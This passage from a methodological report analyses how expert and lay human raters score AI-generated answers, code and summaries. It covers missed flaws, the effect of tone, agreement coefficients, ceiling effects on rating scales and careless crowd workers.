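A rater can also notice a behaviour without taking points off for it. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. The friend-style replies endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist-style ones, but the lay raters found all three about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of them may have noticed the endorsement and seen nothing wrong with it. For such a rater, d is zero, so noticing more would not lower the score. (Whether that preference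 is legitimate is a question of validity.) The experts did not rate helpfulness, so nobody knows whether they would have scored the friend-style replies lower.

### Programmers judging AI-written code

In that comparison, the experts' opinion defined the right answer. Code allows a stricter test, because researchers can establish independently whether it is correct. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result lacks a property it should have. It is correct if it never raises an error on a correct result.

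The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so in the model p is 0.49 and f is 0.26. If each rejection took 3 points off the rating, the correct assertions would average about 4.2 and the incorrect ones about 3.5. The within-answer SDs would be roughly 1.3 and 1.5, about twice the 0.7-point difference between the averages.

That calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to spot, but some were harder to spot than others. One function took two lists and returned the elements they had in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that kept duplicates. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion passes only if it returns two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted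 it. This is a real example of the bottom row of the model's table, because a panel of three such programmers would usually agree that the assertion was fine.

Programmers can also agree on a fault that isn't there. For a different function, only 18% accepted the correct assertion. (Each assertion had about 14 judges on average, so these percentages are rough.)

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. All participants could read Python and most had programmed for one to ten years, so this result doesn't show how programmers compare with laypeople. It does suggest that more years of practice don't guarantee a higher p among people who already have the basic skill.

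Time and the kind of flaw seem to have mattered more. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who wrongly accepted one spent 97. Another ten programmers thought aloud while they worked. The easier assertions were mostly ones they could check clause by clause against the function's description, such as those missing a requirement. A flaw like the one with the duplicates is hard to find this way because every clause looks reasonable until someone tries the right example.

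The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed their mistakes. Plain-English explanations written by a language model did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion did, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

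An older study found a similar miss rate for complete answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) showed 12 people with programming backgrounds, 11 of them students, questions from Stack Overflow. Each question came with one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The participants could search the web and run the code, but had only 20 minutes, enough for about five questions. They failed to identify incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time, which gives a p of 0.61, again in the range where scores vary most.

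Six of the 12 participants blamed the misses on their own lack of expertise, but a statistical test found no significant link between knowing the topic and overlooking errors. The test could easily have missed a real effect, because there were so few participants and they were allowed to skip topics they didn't know. Still, the result fits earlier research, which *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) summarizes as showing that both novices and experts find errors in AI-written code hard to detect.

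### How tone hides errors

Seven participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations were logical, thorough and easy to read. If presentation can make errors harder to notice, then p depends partly on the answer, and the same rater may catch an error in one wording and miss it in another.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving language models hidden instructions to write in either an authoritative, persuasive tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Crowd workers then marked which outputs contained factual errors, inconsistencies with the request and other faults. For comparison, the three researchers annotated a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. These "experts" were developers who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they concede that their annotations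 were not strictly unbiased.

The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers in the models' ordinary tone, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. The workers, however, reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones. The hesitant tone apparently made them suspicious of true statements, which raises f as well as p.

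Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of this. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different question, and the workers rated it below the genuine one more than 97% of the time. In the same experiment, the workers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high when nearly everyone marks "no error". Five raters who all overlook a false statement therefore increase measured agreement, even though they have all missed the error.

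Factual errors also had little effect on quality ratings when workers did report them. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of workers rate the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, and estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Across the outputs with varied tone, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, though part of this may be because good answers can come across as more assertive. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, but the finding is more about readers than models, and newer systems write at least as fluently.

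Laypeople's ratings of medical answers show the same insensitivity. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians judged the accuracy of 150 answers by a language model, of which 56% were classed as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. Laypeople then rated a selection of both kinds, along with doctors' answers from an online health platform. They rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. However, "less accurate" often meant only that most of the physicians had answered "maybe" when asked if the answer was accurate, so even an expert might have deducted only a point or two. The doctors' answers were also hastily written in places, which may have lowered their ratings from lay readers.

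### Are experts generally more severe?

Results like these can make experts look severe and laypeople lenient even when the experts are only noticing more errors. A rater who notices more errors takes points off flawed answers only, whereas a severe rater scores every answer lower. Knowledge can also raise a score, when an expert recognizes that a surprising claim is true and a layperson isn't sure.

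In the model, suppose experts see 90% of flaws and wrongly mark down 5% of sound answers, lay raters see 50% and wrongly mark down 25%, and a perceived flaw lowers a rating by 3 points. If 60% of the answers are flawed, the experts' average is 3.32 and the lay raters' is 3.80. If only 10% are flawed, the experts average 4.60 and the lay raters 4.18. The averages are equal when a third of the answers are flawed. Experts would therefore rate a poor chatbot lower than lay raters would and a good one higher, even if neither group changed how it rated.

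Most of the evidence for lay leniency is consistent with this. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The paper suggests that the workers gave speakers credit for meaning well, while the experts rated what the speakers had written. If so, the two groups differed more in their standards than in their severity.

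*The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (Abeysinghe and Circi, 2024), a small study, describes its expert rater as somewhat stricter than its novice, but the scores show a less clear difference. Abeysinghe and Circi built a GPT-3.5 chatbot that answered questions about education reports. One expert, who had worked with the reports for over two years, and one novice rated its answers to 40 questions on five criteria. The paper gives median scores for each criterion on five types of question, which makes 25 pairs of medians. The expert's median is lower in ten pairs, higher in six and the same in nine.

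The pattern within those pairs is more informative than the count. For questions that asked the chatbot to recall a fact, the expert's median for correctness was 2 and the novice's was 5, as one would expect if the expert recognized wrong facts. For questions that tested understanding, the expert gave a 5 and the novice a 3. An expert who was simply harsher would not have given the higher rating there. With only one expert and one novice, however, any difference may be personal, and the alpha for correctness was just 0.12.

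In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians rated 70 ChatGPT-3.5 answers to hospital staff's questions about medication. The physician with 23 years of experience, a specialist in clinical pharmacology, reported factual errors in 56% of the answers, compared with 33% for the physician with four years and 46% for the physician with one. The least experienced physician, who reported more errors than the one with four years, was training in toxicology as well as internal medicine, so relevant knowledge may have mattered more than years of experience.

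The specialist also reported errors in 17% of the physicians' answers, compared with 6% and 7% for the other two. The three sometimes counted omissions as errors, so the specialist may have defined errors more broadly as well as noticed more of them.

Despite these differences, all three gave the chatbot's answers a median of 2 for quality of information, which left the specialist little room to score lower. The physicians also recognized almost every chatbot answer as AI-written, which could have given them a shared reason for a low score. For quality of language, the specialist's median was lower than the others' for both the chatbot's answers (3, against 4 and 5) and the physicians' answers (4, against 5 and 5). Scoring lower regardless of who wrote the answer is consistent with real severity, but this pattern came from one rater, on the criterion that least requires knowledge of pharmacology.

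The clearest counter-example comes from gastroenterology. In *When AI speaks like a specialist* (De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues, 2025), six specialists in inflammatory bowel disease and six gastroenterologists without that specialty rated answers to 25 common questions from patients. ChatGPT-4 had written one answer to each question and human specialists the other. The specialist raters gave higher scores overall, 4.32 against 3.95, and on each of the four criteria. For accuracy, the averages were 4.44 and 3.96. (In their discussion, De Cristofaro and colleagues describe the specialists as more critical and the others as more generous, which contradicts their own results. Several standard deviations in their tables also repeat implausibly, so I would not compare the two groups' spreads.)

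These answers were probably mostly sound. If so, the specialists could confirm this, while the general gastroenterologists may have deducted a point where they were unsure. Similarly, in SummEval, the developers rated the accurate summary about the palace guard higher than the crowd workers did.

Laypeople are not always lenient either. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients compared chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. For messages about medical decisions, the patients rated the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. For messages asking for general information, they trusted both about equally.

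## How training, discussion and the scale itself narrow expert scores

Experts' scores for the same answer can be close together even when the experts notice no more than other raters. They may have learned the same definition of a criterion, discussed their differences or come from the same small group. The scale can also limit how much their scores differ.

### A shared reading of the criteria

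Raters can notice the same things about a summary and still score it differently because they define "coherence" differently. If a summary consists of five clear sentences in no particular order, a rater who thinks coherence means that every sentence makes sense might give it a 5, while one who thinks it means that the sentences build on one another might give it a 2. Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, told their raters that a coherent summary "should not just be a heap of related information". Raters who follow that definition will all score the unordered summary low, and the three-point difference disappears.

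The best test of whether raters have really come to share a reading is to have them score new material separately. The raters in *FactPICO* (2024) checked plain-language summaries of medical studies, including whether each summary described the patients and the outcomes correctly. They agreed poorly on the first 30 documents. Clearer instructions helped, but the raters still disagreed a good deal about patients and outcomes, so they discussed their ratings and settled how to answer those questions. They then rated 15 new documents independently. Agreement on these was higher than on all 75 documents together, so the discussion seems to have taught the raters something they could apply elsewhere. (The 15 documents may also have been easier, or the raters may have improved with practice.)

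Training doesn't always bring experts this close to agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skills such as resolving conflicts, and their kappas were only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

Raters can also share an interpretation of the scale that is wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the scoring instructions for LLM judges made them agree more with one another but no more with humans. Human raters may respond differently to clearer instructions, but the result is a reason to measure the two kinds of agreement separately.

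### Agreement reached by discussion

Siledar and colleagues also used discussion and report agreement before and after it. Their dataset, SUMMEVAL-OP, covers 32 Amazon products with eight customer reviews each. Each product has 13 summaries of its reviews, one by a person and 12 by different models. Three master's students who had written about opinion summarization or were working on it scored every summary from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, for a total of 8,736 ratings. This report classes these students as developers.

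Whenever two of the students differed by 2 or more points, all three discussed the summary until their scores were at most 1 point apart. This is stricter than the second round in SummEval, where the raters only had to reconsider their scores. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for both rounds.

| Criterion | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | 0.64 | 0.82 |
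| Faithfulness to the reviews | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Before the discussion, the students agreed most on aspect coverage and faithfulness. Siledar and colleagues point out that a rater can check both against the reviews. The students agreed least on specificity, and alpha for specificity rose the most after the discussion.

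Much of the increase follows from the rule. If three whole-number scores are at most 1 point apart, their SD is either 0 or 0.58, so the squared within-answer SD averages at most 0.33. Alpha is 1 minus that average divided by the squared pooled SD. With a pooled SD of 1 point, alpha would therefore be at least 0.67, the conventional minimum, even if the students had settled every dispute at random.

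The final scores also don't show how raters resolved a disagreement. Suppose three raters give a summary 5, 4 and 2 for faithfulness. They might compromise on a 4, close to their first-round average of 3.67, without learning anything about the summary. Or the third rater might point to a claim that appears in none of the reviews, and the others might lower their scores to 2. The SD falls from 1.53 to 0 in both cases, but in the second the average drops to 2 because the raters found an unsupported claim.

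Agreement after discussion is not independent evidence of accuracy. Averaging several ratings helps because raters who work separately make different mistakes, which partly cancel. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes a contest at a country fair, reported in 1907, where the average guess of an ox's weight was very close to the truth. If each rater's error has an SD of 1 point and the errors are independent, the error of a three-person average has an SD of 0.58 points (1/√3). If the three raters instead agree on a common score through discussion, that score may be better than any of them would have given alone, but it counts as one judgment, not three.

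Raters may give way because they think a colleague knows better or because they dislike being the odd one out, two motives that *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes. Giving way for the first reason can improve a score if the colleague does know better. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that whether influence made groups more accurate depended on how the first estimates were distributed and how much a few members dominated. Discussion can therefore help, and a panel with one well-informed rater may need it.

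Showing raters the reference answers has a similar effect. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 candidates for an annotation job labelled 34 messages from group discussions of chess puzzles. Their average kappa with a reference set of labels was 0.494, and it rose to 0.884 after they saw the reference and revised their labels. According to the paper, the second figure measures how candidates responded to the reference, not independent reliability.

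Agreement is more informative when people haven't discussed their answers. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowd workers sorted app reviews and similar comments into categories. Categories chosen by more workers were generally correct more often.

### Choosing raters who agree

Raters on a panel can also think alike from the start. In *GANDR* (2026), which concerns AI answers to legal questions, two research collaborators rated 120 answers without knowing which system had written them. Their weighted kappa was 0.979, close to perfect agreement. Both gave a 5 to every answer that the LLM judge had given a 4. They evidently shared a boundary between 4 and 5 that differed from the judge's. Their agreement doesn't show which boundary is better, and a third rater from elsewhere might not have shared theirs.

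*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) shows more clearly how much agreement depends on who is on the panel. Different combinations of five annotators followed the same guidelines to find enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, in separate batches of text. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753, so a researcher who hired only the best-matched pair would have reported that the task was reliable. The paper attributes most of the variation in alpha to the combination of annotators and little to the texts.

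*A Needle in a Haystack* describes a deliberate search for Mechanical Turk workers who would agree with one another about summaries. The researchers started with 200 workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The workers read definitions and examples of six criteria and explained the task in their own words. They then answered yes or no on each criterion for three summaries, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. One summary came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, and 62 workers failed to follow it. Twenty-six workers passed, eight with no mistakes and 18 with one. These 26 could then take an endurance test of about an hour, which involved rating 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on whether each captured the important content. Twelve finished the test.

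The 12 screened workers agreed with one another more than three language generation researchers did on the same test, with an alpha of 0.396 compared with 0.201. Eight of the 12 then judged how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 unscreened workers.

Carefully chosen lay raters can agree with one another more closely than experts do. To see whether the screened lay raters were also right, the researchers compared their median scores with the experts' on 50 randomly chosen questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, and say that the interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

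Both figures are puzzling. One would expect an interval that wide from about ten questions, not 50. The paper also prints the medians for all 50 questions, which give a rank correlation of about 0.32, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.55. The screened workers therefore probably agreed somewhat with the experts, but much less than their agreement with one another would suggest. With an alpha of 0.534, the combined score of eight workers should have a reliability of about 0.90. The experts' scores weren't just noise either, since they correlated with GPT-4's at 0.83.

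Some of the individual scores are strange. One question asked whether a sentence about how rarely some chief executives speak to the press contained all the information in "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". The experts gave a median of 1, but the screened workers and eight workers from CloudResearch, a separate recruitment service, gave a 5. For two sentences about red panda cubs that differed only in "on the Isle of Man" and "in the Isle of Man", the experts' median was 5 and the screened workers' was 2. People who had passed such a demanding test probably didn't make these mistakes through ignorance. They may have stopped paying attention, or some scores may have been matched to the wrong summaries.

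The same researchers also tried selecting workers after the ratings were collected, using MACE, a program that estimates each worker's competence from the ratings alone. Stricter thresholds raised alpha among the 276 unscreened workers from 0.080 to 0.380, 0.472 and finally 0.754, but the strictest kept only 7.6% of the workers, who covered just 18 of the 30 tasks. MACE has no correct ratings to compare against, so it tends to favour workers whose ratings fit those of others. If most workers share a mistake, it can give a low competence estimate to a worker who avoids it.

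Dropping answers has the same effect as dropping raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had pairs of graduate students rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5. The students' weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 when Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the roughly 10% of responses on which the two ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. They describe the remaining data as high quality, but kappa is bound to rise when the worst disagreements are removed. The remaining labels are unchanged, and the removed responses may have been the ones with a flaw that only one student noticed.

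### The end of the scale

Scores near the top of a scale cannot be far apart on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible SD for a group with mean m is

SD ≤ √((5 − m)(m − 1))

Every score x lies between 1 and 5, so (5 − x)(x − 1) is never negative. Expanding the product gives x² ≤ 6x − 5, so the average of the squared scores is at most 6m − 5, where m is the mean score. The squared SD is the average of the squared scores minus m², so it is at most 6m − 5 − m², which equals (5 − m)(m − 1). A group reaches this limit only if all its scores are 1s and 5s.

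| Mean | Largest possible SD |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.00 |
| 4.0 | 1.73 |
| 4.5 | 1.32 |
| 4.9 | 0.62 |
| 5.0 | 0 |

Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, derive the same limit for rating scales of any length. They call it an umbrella because its graph is highest in the middle of the scale and falls to zero at both ends. Their SD divides by the number of scores, n, while the SD used elsewhere in this report divides by n − 1. Using n − 1 raises the limit by a factor of √(n / (n − 1)), an increase of 22% for three raters and almost nothing for a hundred.

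The limit is rarely reached, but the end of the scale also narrows the spread of scores when raters disagree by ordinary amounts. For example, if five raters could use any number, their scores would always be spaced 1 point apart, but the form accepts nothing above 5.

| Opinions | Scores on the form | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
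| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 | 0.45 |

The raters disagree equally in all three rows, but their SD in the last row is less than a third of that in the first. If the first row came from crowd workers and the last from experts, the experts' smaller SD would only mean that they liked the answer more, though a reader would probably conclude that they had a clearer standard.

The limits of the scale can narrow either group's scores. Experts may all give a 5 to an answer they recognize as sound, and lay raters may all give a 5 to a flawed answer because none of them sees the flaw. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that low SDs at the ends of a scale may come from these floor and ceiling effects rather than agreement. Real differences between items can also disappear there, as when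 two answers both average 5 though one is better.

Current AI output is often good enough that scores bunch near the top of the scale. In SUMMEVAL-OP, most scores are 4s and 5s, and the most common score for fluency, coherence and faithfulness is 5. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models for transit information kiosks, had two people rate responses on several criteria. On four of these, nearly every case got the top score, so the raters could agree almost all the time while kappa was close to zero. Bunched scores can therefore produce both a small SD, which makes raters look consistent, and a low kappa, which makes them look unreliable.

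Mixing good and bad sources raises agreement coefficients such as the intraclass correlation. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 responses from three sources and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.93. The correlation was lower within each source, because its 20 responses differed less in quality. The experts clearly agreed about which source was better, but agreed less about which responses from the same source were better.

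A rough check is to compare each SD with the largest one its mean allows. Suppose that on a 1–5 scale experts have a mean of 4.9 and an SD of 0.4, and lay raters have a mean of 3.8 and an SD of 1.0. The largest possible SDs are 0.62 and 1.83, so the experts' SD is 64% of its limit and the lay raters' is 55%. The experts' smaller SD then no longer clearly shows that they agree more. These percentages don't measure agreement either, because the SD can reach its limit at a mean of 4.9 only if someone gives a 1.

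Taylor and colleagues recommend a model that estimates the opinions behind the scores. It assumes that each rater's opinion lies on a continuous scale, which thresholds divide into the five options, much as in the Rasch model. One version estimates both the mean and the SD of the opinions about each item. This removes some of the compression, but it requires assuming the shape of the distribution beyond the last threshold. If everyone gives an answer a 5, the scores contain almost no information about how much the raters disagree.

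### Training lay raters

Careful screening produced lay raters who agreed with one another, but it rejected most applicants. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, instead tried to train ordinary crowd workers to tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a story, news article or recipe. The workers were detecting authorship, not rating quality, but the researchers had the advantage of knowing the right answers.

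Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Clark and colleagues then gave other workers one of three short lessons before the task. One group got written advice on what to look for and what to ignore. Another practised on three texts and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. The third did the same with pairs of texts, one human and one machine-written. For each lesson, 390 workers judged five texts each.

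| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice | 52% |
| Practice examples | 55% |
| Paired examples | 53% |

Only the practice examples made a statistically significant difference overall, and that difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Alpha was never above 0.11. The examples did change what the workers paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, while remarks about spelling, style and other matters of form became less common. The workers also became more confident, choosing "definitely" for about 65% of the texts, up from 50%, although their accuracy rose by only 5 points.

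Longer practice with feedback seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers, many of them students, 17 pairs of short passages, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who found out only at the end. Only the group with immediate feedback improved during the task.

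Feedback also corrected bad rules of thumb. Without it, a few participants were wrong nearly every time, presumably because they had a mistaken idea of how AI writes. Those who felt most certain did worse than chance. With feedback, certainty was a fairly good sign of being right.

These methods are harder to apply to ratings of quality. A researcher can tell participants who wrote a passage, but there is no such fact about whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4 for coherence, so the feedback has to come from someone's ratings, usually an expert's. Lay raters might then learn to notice what the expert notices, or only to predict the expert's scores, including the expert's mistakes. Either would raise agreement. Training is more reliable for factual errors and broken code, because the researcher can check the answer independently.

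Training can only remove disagreement that comes from the raters or the instructions. If an answer is ambiguous, sensible raters will still disagree about it. Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to find out which of these causes matters most. They gave 33 computer science students an hour of training but deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions. Each student judged 40 pairs of responses twice, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by saying which was better and by how much. Two students judged each pair.

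Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons, but the students disagreed about mostly different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous if two students were at least 3 points apart on it. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The preference implied by a student's two scores matched the student's stated preference only 60% of the time.

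Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.11, so some items did produce large disagreements in both formats. With only two raters per item, a large disagreement may be due to chance, which would make the overlap low even if the students had done the same task twice. No student repeated the same task, so the effect of the format can't be separated from ordinary inconsistency. The study compares people with language models, which leaves open how much of the disagreement came from differences between the students.

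## How outliers arise among non-expert raters

Suppose five crowd workers score the same answer from 1 to 5 and give it 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1. The mean is 3.6, the median is 4 and the SD is 1.52. Without the 1, the mean would be 4.25 and the SD 0.5, so one worker's score lowers the mean by 0.65 points and roughly triples the SD.

To find out why the last worker chose a 1, a researcher has to look beyond the five scores, at that worker's scores for other answers, the time between submissions and any reasons the worker was asked to give.

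### What each cause looks like in the data

On a 1-to-5 scale, a worker who clicks at random averages 3, with an SD of 1.41, however good or bad the answers are. These scores don't correlate with anyone else's, but they are only noticeable on excellent and terrible answers, not on mediocre ones. A worker who clicks the same option every time has an SD of 0, and one who always chose 4 would never look like an outlier in the example. In *SOMOS* (Maniati, Vioni and colleagues, 2022), 987 Mechanical Turk workers rated how natural synthetic speech sounded. Each page had clips from 20 speech systems, yet on 3.4% of the pages the worker gave every clip the same score.

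A worker who mistakes 1 for the best score enters a 1 for an intended 5 and a 2 for an intended 4, while a 3 stays a 3. The errors are largest for the best and worst answers, and the worker's scores correlate negatively with everyone else's, which random clicking would not produce over many answers. The 1 in the example may have been an intended 5. A researcher who spots the reversal can correct the scores by subtracting each from 6. Workers gave a recording of a real person a 1 or a 2 for naturalness on 9.7% of the pages in SOMOS. Maniati and colleagues treat this as a sign of unreliable work, and a reversed scale is one possible cause.

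Workers who misunderstand a criterion apply the wrong standard consistently. In *One Tool, Many Languages* (Koppel, Premtoon and Solar-Lezama, 2018), workers compared programs that people and a software tool had rewritten. They were told to put correctness first, but in trial runs they tended to prefer simple programs even when the rewriting was wrong. Skilled raters can also read a criterion differently. One of the English teachers hired to rate stories for *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) did not count punctuation errors as grammar errors. Such a rater's scores differ from the others' on one criterion, mostly for answers that share some feature. The outlier can also be the rater who understood the criterion, if most of the panel misread it.

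Guessing produces outliers only on subjects the worker doesn't know. The same person may rate recipes sensibly and tax advice almost at random, so their average reliability describes neither set of ratings well. Some instructions encourage guessing. In late 2024 Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reported that a contractor had told people who rate Google's Gemini models not to skip prompts requiring specialized knowledge, which earlier instructions had told them to skip. When raters guess instead of skipping, the data doesn't show which prompts they lacked the knowledge to rate.

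Finally, a worker may have read the answer carefully, understood the question and disagreed with the other raters. Such a worker agrees with the others on most answers and would probably give the same unusual score a week later, whereas someone clicking at random would repeat a score only one time in five.

### How careless scores bunch the averages

A single careless score produces an outlier. Many careless scores pull all the averages toward the same value. Let c be the share of scores that contain no information about the answer, and m their average. If the remaining scores average q, then

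mean = (1 − c)q + cm

If half the scores are uninformative and average 3, an answer worth 5 gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, and an answer worth 1 gets 2, so the real gap of 4 points shrinks to 2. Subtracting the means of any two answers cancels the term cm, so the gap is always (1 − c) times its true size. If the careless workers tend to click 4 instead, the averages rise to 4.5 and 2.5 but are still 2 points apart.

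Random clicking also widens the spread of ratings within each answer. If the careful half agrees perfectly and the other half clicks at random, the SD is 1.41 instead of 0 for both the answer worth 5 and the answer worth 1. For a large set of answers, half worth 5 and half worth 1, Krippendorff's alpha falls from 1 to 0.33. Hiring more workers of the same kind makes the averages of 4 and 2 more precise but does not move them back to 5 and 1.

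Careless scoring and overlooked flaws both narrow the gap between the average scores of good and bad answers, but only careless scoring lowers the scores of good answers. SummEval's crowd workers gave mid-scale scores on average even to an accurate, well-written summary, which fits carelessness better than a failure to notice flaws.

If careless scores are equally common for every answer, they change the order of the answers only by chance. This may be why the ratings in SOMOS still ranked the 200 speech systems well. Maniati and colleagues considered about 40% of the pages of ratings suspicious, but the workers' average scores for the systems had a rank correlation of 0.90 with an experienced linguist's scores. Each system had 100 clips, and at least 17 people rated each clip.

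### English teachers and Mechanical Turk workers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how much such problems affect a comparison between people and a language model. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a user's story, and had GPT-2, a 2019 model, write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. In the experiments below, the workers lived in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

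Karpinska and colleagues had the human stories rated on three days, with new workers each time. Other workers rated the GPT-2 stories alone, and another group saw the human and GPT-2 stories for the same prompt side by side. Three English teachers scored all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second set.

| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
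|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side, human stories | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
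| Workers, side by side, GPT-2 stories | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |

The teachers thought the human stories were much more relevant than GPT-2's, by 1.28 points. When workers saw only one kind of story, their gap was between 0.02 and 0.27 points, depending on the day. (In their discussion, Karpinska and colleagues give the workers' GPT-2 scores as 4.11, 3.71 and 3.37, but these are the day 1 scores for human stories.)

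The day also affected the other comparisons. The day 2 workers gave the human stories lower scores for grammar than other workers gave GPT-2's stories. They also gave the human stories higher scores for likability than the workers on days 1 and 3 did. Their alphas were between −0.04 and 0.02, so they agreed with each other about as much as they would by chance. Most workers rated only one or two stories while a very few rated more than half of them, so a day's results may depend heavily on which prolific workers take the job.

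Many of the Mechanical Turk workers submitted ratings too quickly to have read the stories. The platform reports a working time for each task, but some workers inflate it by accepting many tasks at once and then submitting them in quick succession, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. One worker with a reported average of 360 seconds had a median of 13 seconds between submissions. The teachers took about 70 seconds to rate a human-written story and 87 to rate one by GPT-2. Removing every worker with a median below 40 seconds removed 42% of the ratings on average, and up to 72% in a single experiment. On day 2, this raised the average coherence rating of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

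Carelessness doesn't fully explain the small gaps, because workers who saw the two stories side by side had much larger ones, at 62% to 68% of the teachers' for coherence, relevance and likability. By the formula above, that would mean about a third of their scores were uninformative. For workers who saw one story at a time, at least 79% of the relevance scores would have to be uninformative to produce such small gaps. Both groups had to meet the same requirements, so they probably didn't differ that much in carelessness. More likely, workers who had seen only GPT-2 stories judged them by a lower standard.

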